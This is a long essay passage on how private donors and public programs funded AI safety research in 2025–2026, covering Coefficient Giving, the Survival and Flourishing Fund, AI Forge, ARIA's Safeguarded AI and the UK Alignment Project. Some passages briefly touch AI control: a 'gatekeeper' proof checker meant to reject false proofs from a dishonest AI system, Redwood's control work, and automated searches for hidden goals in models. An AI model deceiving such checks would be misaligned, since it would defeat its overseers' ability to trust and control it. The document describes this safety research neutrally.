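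BlueDot Impact's grants are smaller. *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes the program's first 77 awards, which totaled a little over $50,000 and were mostly a few hundred dollars each for computing. The program has now made 1,362 awards worth $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each. Grantees must submit a short report within 60 days of finishing.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* describes it as "structured to be fast" but gives no turnaround time. It says the fund has raised more than $30 million and committed more than 150 grants.

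Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, planned to spend roughly $40 million in five months through its 2025 *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which listed 21 research areas. Applicants first sent 300 words. The staff aimed to reply within two weeks and invite strong applicants to submit a full plan and budget. For a small grant, that plan and a short video call would probably be enough, while larger requests led to more discussion. This process let the staff turn down a weak idea after reading a page and save the slow checks for expensive proposals.

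### Where small, quick grants fit

Computing credits are the easiest case because the researcher knows the price and the credits are hard to spend on anything else, so the funder needs little trust. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, the AI company's service for further training of models, for safety research on models that anyone can download. Speed is valuable here because new models come out so often. In its call, Open Philanthropy expected that companies might release a new most capable system several times in 2025, weeks or months apart. A researcher who waits two months for money to test one of them may be testing an old model by the time the money arrives.

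A bridge salary supports someone between jobs or larger grants. If the money comes a month late, the researcher may already have taken other work. In October 2023 Joel Becker, one of Manifund's regrantors, paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's time so that, instead of applying for jobs, Long could study whether AI systems might be conscious. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026).

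Quick grants also suit first projects, which often aim only to learn whether an idea deserves more money. In 2023, four regrantors gave $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, who were starting on a new approach to interpretability and later founded the research group Timaeus. Hoogland says the grant let them begin months earlier. Richardson (2025) writes in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, a review for Manifund, that they would probably have found funding later anyway.

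In its 2026 appeal to donors, Manifund makes a much bigger claim for the same grant. Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treats its grant as an investment and calculates that it has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than all the regranting money Manifund has ever had. But Manifund picked this example after seeing which grantee had prospered, and the figure measures how much a later funder liked the group, not how good its research was. If Richardson is right, the regrantors mainly sped Timaeus up by a few months.

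Fast grants are a poor fit for laboratories, which have to hire people, because few people will leave a secure job for one with six months of funding. Manifund recommends larger, slower funders for an organization's yearly budget, and Open Philanthropy's call required more checks and set a higher bar for new institutes. Regrantors can still top up an established group, as they did with Forethought, but other funders then pay for most of its budget.

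Long theoretical programs gain even less from speed. Cutting the wait from ten weeks to one saves nine weeks, which is most of a three-month experiment but only about 3 percent of a five-year program. A theorist funded by quick six-month grants would have to apply ten times in five years and have something to show each time, though even the Hughes investigators took most of five years to pull ahead. A small grant could still pay a theorist to develop an idea into a full proposal, much as a DARPA manager pays for a seedling, and the funder could then review the main award more slowly.

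### Strangers and acquaintances

Quick decisions may favor people the funder already knows. A reviewer with two days can't do much to investigate an unfamiliar applicant, so reputation is likely to count for more. The organizers of Fast Grants had expected top universities to have plenty of money and most of the good work they found to come from elsewhere. A large share of their grants went to the top 20 institutions, even though they didn't ask reviewers to score an applicant's institution. They don't say what share of applicants worked at those institutions, so reviewers may have been swayed by prestige or may simply have seen more strong projects from them.

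The timing of a call can also favor the well connected. UC Riverside's *Fast Grants Submissions have Reopened* (2020) reported that the organizers planned to close the second round as soon as they had enough good applications, which rewarded people who heard about it early. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had no application process in early 2025, according to a draft profile by Manifund (2025) that Manifund now marks as out of date. The fund's manager, JueYan Zhang, might contact a researcher, or the researcher could contact Zhang. BlueDot Impact tells applicants that members of its community are more likely to get a grant.

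Manifund considers personal acquaintance an advantage, and it allowed the Timaeus grant to be made quickly. Evan Hubinger, one of the four regrantors, had already mentored Hoogland, so he knew things about the work that other donors didn't. Investigating a stranger with an equally good idea would have taken longer.

Supporters of quick grants reply that short forms make it easier for strangers to apply. At half an hour each, the 6,000 applicants to Fast Grants spent about 3,000 hours on the form, or roughly 12 hours per grant awarded. A 40-hour proposal would have raised that to over 900 hours per grant. Someone with a 4 percent chance can reasonably spend half an hour on an application but probably not a week. Forms may take longer than funders state, though. The organizers of Lightspeed Grants, a $5 million round in 2023, said their form should take one to two hours but warned that nervous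 applicants often spend much longer than necessary.

A short application doesn't guarantee unknown researchers a fair chance, because reviewers already know a prominent applicant's work but have to judge a stranger on 300 words alone. Fast Grants received almost no spam in 2020, before chatbots could fill in a 15-minute form in seconds. A funder who now receives thousands of plausible applications will be tempted to choose the names they recognize.

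A two-stage application lets the funder spend the time saved on the first stage getting to know the strangers who pass it. Very small grants also help, because a few hundred dollars of computing lets an unknown student finish an experiment that the next funder can judge. BlueDot Impact has made enough grants to test whether this works for outsiders. It could publish the success rates of applicants from inside and outside its community, along with what each group produced.

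## How private donors decide AI safety grants in 2026

Manifund and BlueDot Impact will probably give out about $10 million between them in 2026. Coefficient Giving expects to commit roughly a hundred times as much, mostly through large awards for work that its staff seek out. It works much like ARPA's computing office under Licklider and Roberts, except that its money is private and comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

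### How Coefficient Giving picks grantees

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (which includes training new researchers). That is slightly more than it committed in all of 2025 ($351 million) and over twice what it committed in 2024 ($168 million). It expects to pass $1 billion by the end of the year.

Other counts of Coefficient Giving's 2025 giving are higher. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, puts the figure at over $400 million. The public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general, add up to about the same amount. Those funds probably also pay for work that the $351 million leaves out, such as AI policy.

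According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an award usually begins when a staff member, the grant investigator, notices a person or organization and arranges a conversation. If it goes well, the investigator writes a short note to a senior colleague, who decides whether the idea deserves more time. The investigator then asks what the group wants to do, what could go wrong, and what it would do with grants of different sizes. This investigation normally takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, while complex multi-year grants take four to six months. The investigator then writes up the case for approval.

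Coefficient Giving shortened this process in the spring of 2026. Staff need only one approval and now skip steps for grants that are clearly good enough. Some senior staff also have a small budget for "discretionary" grants that don't need the standard approval. After approval, a separate body such as the Good Ventures Foundation does the legal checks and pays the grant. It can refuse, but more than 99.5 percent of the grants that reach it go through.

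Most grantees never enter a competition, though funders occasionally hold open calls, such as the $40 million one in 2025. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened another, Project Tailwind, for people who want to start ambitious AI safety organizations. The funder especially hopes to attract staff from the leading AI companies.

Private donors decide AI safety grants without a panel to score the proposals. According to 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, AI safety grantmakers mostly use rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They also ask people who have worked with the applicant. 80,000 Hours gives an example based on several real cases, in which an applicant's last project fell apart because they screamed at their staff, but they have since had anger management training and seem to get on with their new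 team. A panel would not learn this from a written proposal.

A Coefficient Giving investigator usually needs only one colleague's approval for a grant, much as Licklider needed only his director's. The terms afterward are also similar. Coefficient Giving doesn't ask for formal written reports by default, and investigators typically check in with grantees about every six months. Investigators also suggest projects. While at Coefficient Giving, Julian Hazell proposed that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered one, and his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

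Each AI grantmaker also handles a similar amount of money to ARPA's staff. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, says a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Roberts's staff at ARPA each handled $10 million to $20 million, which is very roughly $80 million to $170 million today. Roberts gave each person that much to attract good managers, while Coefficient Giving sees its large sums per person as the result of a staff shortage. Hazell (2026) guessed in March, in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, that only 30 to 60 people in the world did this job.

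Licklider and Roberts were researchers who knew the technical work firsthand. 80,000 Hours asks grantmakers for at least a baseline understanding of AI safety, and says that experience as an investor, manager or recruiter helps. Grantmakers with only that background may judge character and management very well, but they have to rely on others to tell them whether a technical plan makes sense. NIH reviewers judged work in their own area better than other work, despite some bias, so a grantmaker without technical knowledge may lack part of the advantage that is supposed to justify trusting an insider.

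### The $160 million award to Resolution

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new organization that absorbed Timaeus. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), leads Resolution. The other founders include Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment, and two more people from UK AISI.

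Resolution wants reasons to believe, before anyone trains a superhuman AI system, that the system will behave well in situations its developers can't control. For example, it hopes to prove under simplifying assumptions that a training method, such as having AI systems debate each other, leaves only a small chance of unsafe behavior. It also plans to run experiments and to have AI systems do much of the research. The founders say all of their approaches could fail.

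Resolution initially set out to raise $100 million to $150 million. It says the process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, compared with the four to six months that Coefficient Giving says is usual for complex grants. Of the award, $108 million is firm and a further $52 million depends on successful hiring and computing needs. ARPA gave MIT's Project MAC about $240 million in today's money, but over seven years.

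The condition on Resolution's $52 million guards against giving Resolution money it can't use, which is a real danger for an organization that wants 40 to 80 staff within two years in a field with few experienced researchers. Unlike a DARPA-style milestone payment, the money doesn't depend on proving a theorem or reaching a score, so the condition gives no protection if the research leads nowhere.

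Resolution has a lot of freedom within the grant. A handful of research directors will report to Irving and have "substantial autonomy" over their research direction, team culture and hiring. The list of research areas isn't fixed and will depend partly on which directors join. Coefficient Giving has also trusted Irving's group to choose grants for others. The firm part of the award includes a small regranting budget, which Resolution plans to spend on alignment research elsewhere and on shared infrastructure for the field.

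Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, though Resolution wants to raise larger sums from several sources later. By contrast, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit with 15 researchers at the start of 2026, raised over $30 million in 2025 from five main supporters, including Coefficient Giving, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). FAR.AI would presumably survive losing any one of the five.

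### Redwood, Epoch and a new institute for mathematicians

Three other awards from 2026 show how Coefficient Giving treats groups it knows well and one that didn't exist yet.

| Recipient | Amount | What the funder had to go on | Limits on the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $108 million, plus $52 million conditional | The founders' earlier research | None on research topics within alignment; hiring and computing conditions on the last third |
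| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Earlier grants, and well-known work on AI control | Probably the usual light terms |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Four years of earlier support | Probably the usual light terms |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million to start | Tsimerman's standing as a mathematician | A set purpose: drawing top mathematicians into AI safety |

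Redwood's new funding follows a $36.6 million grant in November 2025, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Coefficient Giving grantmakers Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott recommended it. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress and publishes the data, is getting more than twice what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity and add work on the economics of AI.

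For Redwood and Epoch, the investigators could look at what earlier funding had produced. They had no such evidence for Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal. Coefficient Giving approved his $10 million grant 12 days after first talking to him. Fast Grants took about as long to decide on its later applications, for grants that were about 50 times smaller on average. Tsimerman's is an initial grant, which reduces the risk because Coefficient Giving can wait to see whom he recruits before giving more.

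All four awards belong in the same corner of the two-by-two table of trust in the manager and trust in the grantee as ARPA's computing office in the 1960s. Resolution is the clearest case, because its announcements describe both the quick decision and the freedom that followed. Redwood and Epoch belong there if their grants carry Coefficient Giving's default terms. Tsimerman's institute is nearer the middle, since it has a narrow purpose and no promise of a second grant. All four face a renewal review, as the Hughes investigators did, but after two or three years instead of seven.

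### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines opinions

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF designed the S-process, short for "simulation process", to use individual judgment without putting one official in charge.

The fund appoints a different group of "recommenders" for each round. Each recommender studies the applications and estimates how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant, given how much the applicant already has. For a small organization, the first $100,000 might matter much more than the fifth. The recommenders vote on which applications to discuss first, discuss them, and revise their estimates. Meanwhile, Tallinn describes how much he values giving each recommender more money to allocate. Software simulates how the recommenders would spend different budgets and combines the results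 into a list of grants. Tallinn can then make final adjustments.

As a simplified example, suppose two recommenders control $500,000 each. The first thinks a dollar to group X is worth 10 and a dollar to group Y is worth 6, and the second thinks X is worth 0 and Y is worth 7. A funder who went by averages would give Y the whole million if Y could use it, because Y averages 6.5 and X averages 5. Under the S-process, the first recommender's half goes to X and the second's goes to Y. A critic can't veto a grant just by giving a low score, so the divisive proposal that scores 9, 9 and 3 would probably do well.

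In 2025, twelve recommenders distributed $34.3 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. They were divided into a main track, a freedom track and a fairness track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, got $1.56 million from the freedom track and $46,000 from the main track. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, got $1.25 million from the main track and $26,000 from the freedom track. The recommenders may have disagreed less than these figures suggest, because once one group has funded an organization well, more money from another group does less good.

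The fund also used averaging to distribute about a tenth of its money, through a simulated recommender whose values were the average of everyone's. FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 this way, more than it got from the three human tracks combined.

The drawback is that a round takes six to eight months. Trusted individuals called speculators can therefore approve an early payment, usually within a month, and an applicant needs one to be sure of a place in the round. By the end of the 2025 round, the fund had already paid out $6.2 million of the money it recommended. Speculators sometimes approved more than the recommenders did. The Secure AI Project, for example, received $520,000 in advance, but the recommenders later recommended only $383,000. SFF also announced an "Initiative Committee" for 2024, which makes grants without applications. So even this fund gives a few people wide discretion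 when it wants to move quickly.

Nearly all the 2025 awards were for general support of an organization or research program. Tallinn's fund therefore resembles the Hughes institute more than ARPA, in that a group chooses the grantees and lets them decide how to spend the money. Its grants are shorter, though, and applicants must reapply each round.

### The other private funders

The other private funders are much smaller than Coefficient Giving. The figures are rough public estimates from summer 2026, and some money is counted twice because these funders also give to one another.

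| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises large donors and runs funds of its own |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Funds work on model safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity, among other causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Funds work on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
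| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million | Runs S-process rounds |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Funds academic research |
| Lightcone Commons | not yet open | $20 million | Runs a quicker S-process, four rounds a year |

The 2026 figures for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are the least certain. Longview's is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give at least $1 billion this year across all its causes, and the share that counts as AI safety is a guess. By the same estimates, it has two AI safety staff, each of whom would be responsible for more money than a first-year grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. Some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 money will also go to climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

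Individual researchers have also relied on the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000. The fund is reorganizing and has warned that payments may be late.

### Money from Anthropic's owners and staff

The largest potential source of new money is Anthropic, which went public on November 19, 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three channels. The company put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, into a Public Benefit Fund, but it hasn't given a timetable for spending the money or fully explained who will govern the fund. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, which Anthropic will match with perhaps $53 billion more. The seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but the company's filing calls these pledges voluntary and revocable.

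Very little of the wealth from Anthropic's IPO can be donated yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait up to a year, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, because global health and animal welfare charities are hoping for donations too. Before the IPO, Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff together could give about $37 billion a year. If 5 percent of that went to AI safety, it would be about $1.9 billion, nearly double what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year.

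A fall in AI share prices would shrink these gifts. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and stood at $87.64 two trading days later. TNW points out that the budget for checking AI companies might then fall just when they needed more checking. Older donors are exposed as well. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic and moved their stake, now worth billions, into a nonprofit in 2025. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn is heavily invested in AI too. A commenter replied that money may matter less if AI has crashed. That seems right if prices fall because progress has stalled, but much less so if the cause is an accident or a government shutdown.

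### Why the funders are in a hurry

Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for moving quickly. AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, so research that starts later may come too late. It also expects a wave of new donations, and because organizations need time to hire and plan, a group that gets money now will be able to use much larger gifts well in two years. Coefficient Giving says most of its work would be worth doing even if AI progressed more slowly, and only one of its teams plans for rapid progress.

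Slow grants can also keep new organizations from being founded. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. She thinks they probably wouldn't have founded their organization if the grant had come more slowly. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, says that government won't move as fast as donors can, and that AI companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves.

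But quick money doesn't create experienced researchers. Resolution admits that the field is short of people who could lead new organizations and that its own recruiting may make the shortage worse. Berger told the news site Semafor that government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep their staff. Three of Resolution's founders came from the British institute, so Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant partly paid to move people from public to private work. The move may still be worth it, since Resolution can pay more and buy far more computing.

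### The call for $100 million grants

Some researchers think the funders are still too cautious. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* argues that AI safety needs $1 billion to $50 billion a year over the next two or three years, and that only large amounts of automated research could use that much money so soon. A member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behavior, wrote the post before the Resolution award.

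The post proposes paying in steps. A team would first get about $5 million for a year, $3 million of it for computing, to build an automated system for one kind of safety work, such as searching a model for signs of hidden goals. The team and the funder would agree in advance on what counts as success, normally a graph showing that more spending produces more safety by some measure. If the team succeeded, the funder would quickly add $14 million, and if the trend continued, $108 million, perhaps only a few months later. The team would have to publish its methods.

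This approach is much closer to today's DARPA than to the old one. The funder would need a strong program manager to agree on the test and act quickly on the results, but the grantee would have to keep meeting targets. The post itself raises the main objection, which is that a team may learn to raise its score without making anything safer. For example, a system could find thousands of suspicious features inside a model and still miss the one that mattered. The post argues that such a failure would at least show the funder when to stop, but that works only if someone notices it. A reader also objected that several teams pursuing their own targets would share less than an open network of smaller groups.

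Resolution's award is equally large, but the extra money depends on hiring and computing, so nobody can collect it by inflating a safety score. However, Coefficient Giving will have to judge for itself whether the research is good when Resolution asks for more.

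## Public AI safety programs in the United States and Britain

Governments spend much less on AI safety research than private donors do. Britain's two main programs, Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project, have budgets of £59 million and £27 million, or about $115 million together. A single award from Coefficient Giving, to Resolution, could be worth $160 million. The newest American program, AI Forge, started in June 2026 and capped its first awards at $1.5 million. All three programs require officials to follow more procedure to award money than ARPA's computing office did in the 1960s, though how much more varies a lot.

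### AI Forge

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that DARPA lead a program on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. In June 2026, DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge, which covers the same research areas. They developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models.

On paper, AI Forge closely resembles the programs of the old ARPA. According to DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), it has a program manager, Matthew Marge, and belongs to an office that once again has the name of Licklider's, the Information Processing Techniques Office. But Marge has much less say than Licklider had over the research agenda or the choice of teams.

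The agenda came out of a workshop in January 2026. Eight leading AI companies attended, along with the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports that they agreed on which problems mattered. The resulting list has 15 challenges, which the organizers plan to revisit every six months, according to NSF.

Asking the companies makes sense because DARPA wants universities to work on problems with no immediate commercial payoff, and the companies know which problems they are neglecting. But a consensus among eight companies and 15 agencies will probably leave out ideas that only one of them finds exciting, much as ranking ideas by average score does. Companies may also nominate problems they want someone else to pay to solve. Licklider had to persuade only Ruina that people should work with computers interactively. A workshop of computer makers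 in 1962 might well have left that idea off its list.

A council picks the teams for AI Forge. According to *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, which runs the program's website, the nonprofit Riverside Research posts each call for submissions and passes the replies to the AI Forge Governing Council. The council decides which teams may present at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. Riverside negotiates the contracts, and at the end the teams demonstrate their results to the council. Thirteen government bodies sponsor the program, including NSF and US Cyber Command.

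Each university may submit only one abstract to AI Forge per cycle, of up to five pages, on one challenge. If two arrive, the council considers only the first that follows the rules. Every submission also needs a letter of endorsement from the university's administration. At a university like Carnegie Mellon, where several groups might have a good idea, the administration will therefore do much of the selecting before anyone in government reads an abstract. IPTO, by contrast, put most of its money into a few centers. The AI Forge rule gives a better chance to the smaller universities among its 129 participating institutions, such as Dakota State, but it shuts out the second-best idea at a strong one. Researchers can get around the limit by joining another university's team, which doesn't use up their own university's place.

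Only American universities and military academies can lead a project. An independent group like Redwood Research could take part as a university's partner or subcontractor, with Riverside's approval. The lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, though researchers on ordinary work visas can join a project.

Awards last 12 months. The $1.5 million cap in the first cycle covered salaries and overhead, while applicants estimated their computing needs separately. DARPA originally expected awards of $750,000 to $3 million or higher, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts AI Forge Program RFI*. Teams need approval to change members after the award. The organizers expect the results to carry a permissive open-source license, so other researchers and the AI companies will be able to use them.

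A year is enough to test a method on current models, and a rejected team can soon try again because calls open about every six months. But a year is too short for training people. The budget may pay doctoral students' stipends, but a doctorate takes about five years, so the professor has to find money for the other four elsewhere.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information in three weeks. The first cycle had closed by August 2026, when the GovSignals site showed no active projects. DARPA's page still listed no awards in October, and no announcement seems to have followed. AI Forge has therefore drawn up an agenda and run a competition but has no research to judge yet.

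### The gatekeeper

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives its program directors much more freedom. They serve for three years, with a possible two-year extension, and each builds a program around a personal thesis. The closest public counterpart to Licklider's bet on time-sharing is Safeguarded AI. David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, designed it after spending five years working out how mathematics could make AI trustworthy.

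Ordinary safety tests show that an AI system behaved well in the cases somebody tried. Dalrymple wanted numerical guarantees of the kind that ARIA says people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation. Suppose an AI system will balance a country's power grid. Experts, with AI's help, write a mathematical model of the grid, including its breakdowns and uncertain demand. They also write a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout. The AI system must propose a plan for running the grid, with a proof that the plan meets the specification in the model. A small program checks the proof, and the "gatekeeper" lets the AI system act only if the proof holds.

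This approach does not require trusting the AI system, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and the checker would reject any false proofs that a dishonest system submitted. The weak point is the model of the world. If it omits some way that the grid can fail, the grid can still fail that way even though the proof is correct. People have to write an accurate model and the right specification, which is harder for AI conversations with the public than for a power grid.

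Dalrymple also had a political aim. He hoped that a working example would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

ARIA's selection rules resemble those of ARPA-E, the American energy agency. At least three expert reviewers besides the director assess each full proposal in an initial round, and two of them must come from outside ARIA. According to ARIA, no reviewer can advance or reject a proposal. ARIA prefers a proposal that "spikes" on some criteria to one that does fairly well on all of them. The director puts together a portfolio and defends it at an internal meeting, and the chief executive gives final approval. Directors must stay out of decisions in which they have a conflict of interest, and another director handles those proposals.

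### Dropping an £18 million competition

Safeguarded AI originally had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA planned to give the machine learning money, £18 million or nearly a third of the budget, to a single nonprofit. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, but cancelled the competition shortly before the deadline in late 2025.

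In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains how this happened. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon develop, without his money, much of what the £18 million was meant to buy. He told two colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the teams. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realized that he could. They called the chief executive, who agreed.

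Most public funders probably would not have done this. A typical program has a published call and an expected number of winners, and its officials would have funded the least bad proposal. ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools instead. The forecast also looks sound so far. Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, cites a model that rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit by itself, a job that would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

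The decision also had drawbacks. The competing teams lost their chance at the award, though ARIA had paid them for the preparation. Britain gave up a nonprofit that would have developed this kind of AI under strict rules on governance and security, so the program now relies more on models that private companies control. Dalrymple would have continued the selection if someone senior to him hadn't suggested stopping, so the decision didn't rest on his judgment alone, and in this case supervision made him bolder.

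ARIA later also cancelled a planned second round of projects using gatekeepers in physical systems. The original plan had assumed that AI companies might not make the most dangerous systems openly available, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says this assumption proved wrong. Ammann adds that an international consensus on gatekeepers now looks less likely to arrive in time. The program now aims to let large numbers of AI agents write software and control systems with proofs of correctness, starting with cybersecurity.

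This is still AI safety research in a broad sense, since AI-assisted hacking can do serious harm. But the first version was meant to change how companies deploy powerful AI, while the new one should make software more robust regardless of what they deploy. Someone who thought the gatekeeper was the best idea in the field could reasonably feel that the program had lost its purpose.

Dalrymple handed the program to Nora Ammann in spring 2026, after almost three years, and became a technical adviser. Ammann had helped run the program since before it began. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) describes the handover as part of the model, in which a fixed term forces a director to decide quickly and drop what isn't working. The heads of IPTO also left after a few years and usually passed the job to someone they knew. Choosing an insider keeps the program's relationships and technical knowledge,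 but an outsider might have asked harder questions about what remained of the original thesis.

### What Safeguarded AI pays for now

In May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call for cybersecurity work. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams", at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. A separate "red team" would try to break what they built.

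People have formally verified software by hand, but very slowly. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) cites seL4, the small core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify, or roughly 350 lines per person per year. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of the proving.

The blue teams will work in eight-week cycles. They will build and verify for six weeks, the red team will attack for one, and everyone will spend the last week reviewing the result and choosing the next target, which ARIA's staff must approve. The red team is needed because a proof covers only what the specification mentions, and an attacker may find something that nobody thought to specify. This arrangement is closer to today's DARPA than to the ARPA of the 1960s, because a blue team can choose its methods but will discuss its next target with ARIA six or seven times in just over a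 year.

ARIA gave earlier grantees more time. It set aside £14.2 million for teams building the program's software platform, with projects lasting 27 to 30 months and a decision after the first year on whether to continue, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

Kathleen Fisher is now ARIA's chief executive and approves its selections. At DARPA, Fisher led the HACMS program, which produced formally verified software for vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The software held up when experts attacked it, and the cybersecurity call cites HACMS as its main evidence that the approach can work. Fisher is therefore unusually well qualified to spot a bad proposal in this field, but may be less likely than another chief executive to doubt the field itself.

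It is too early to say much about results. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least 18 theory projects in September 2026, of which at least seven had closed. The theory projects are together supposed to produce one book-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems will write models, specifications and proofs. In April two of the funded mathematicians, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper on combining proofs about the parts of a system into a proof about the whole. Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients.

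These are reasonable products for a program two years in, but none is yet an AI system doing an important job under a proven safety guarantee, which was the original goal. As of December, ARIA had also not announced the winners of the cybersecurity call, although it had planned for them to start work on September 1. Safeguarded AI ends in late 2027, and Ammann is considering another call for applications that year.

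### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the third program, the Alignment Project, as an open international competition. It launched the project in July 2025 with £15 million for grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and welcomed people who had never worked on alignment. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is about one application in 13.

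The official call, *The Alignment Project*, set a deadline of September 10 for initial applications and a date of September 17 for answers. If AISI kept to that timetable, its staff sorted 800 applications in a week. Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to work with a "research sponsor" on the plan and the budget before expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the result. The sponsors did roughly what Licklider did for Fano on Project MAC, but AISI's applicants still had to be judged by the reviewers and the board afterward.

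The open call did bring in people whom an alignment grantmaker might never have met. One award went to a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives shape behavior and will apply that research to controlling AI systems. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, for a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Personal networks are good at finding the best people already in a field but much worse at finding a theorist in another department with one relevant idea.

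The project's budget grew to £27 million by February 2026, when the government announced the awards. If all of it went to the 60 projects, the average award was about £450,000. The first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, ARIA and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund joined later.

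OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total, which might worry anyone who wants alignment research to be independent of AI companies. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the gift doesn't influence selection and only lets AISI fund more projects that have already passed review. This is fairly convincing for the first round, because reviewers had judged the proposals before OpenAI announced its gift. It would be less convincing in a second round, when everyone would know who was paying.

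A smaller question is whether one of the project's advisers had a conflict of interest. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is an expert adviser to the project, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, won one of the awards. UK AISI says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, which is different from scoring applications.

Grantees chose their own subjects but got little time. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* assumed projects of four to six months, which is enough time to find out whether an idea from economics yields anything useful about AI, but not nearly enough to build a group around it. In February the government said a second round was coming, and AISI expected to open it in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* called a similar program "unlikely" in 2026, though the institute does plan other academic grants. AISI has meanwhile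 lost its chief scientist and other staff to Resolution.

A winner whose six-month project went well may therefore have no government program to turn to next. This problem has nothing to do with who chose the projects, so it doesn't come from the caution that panels are often blamed for.

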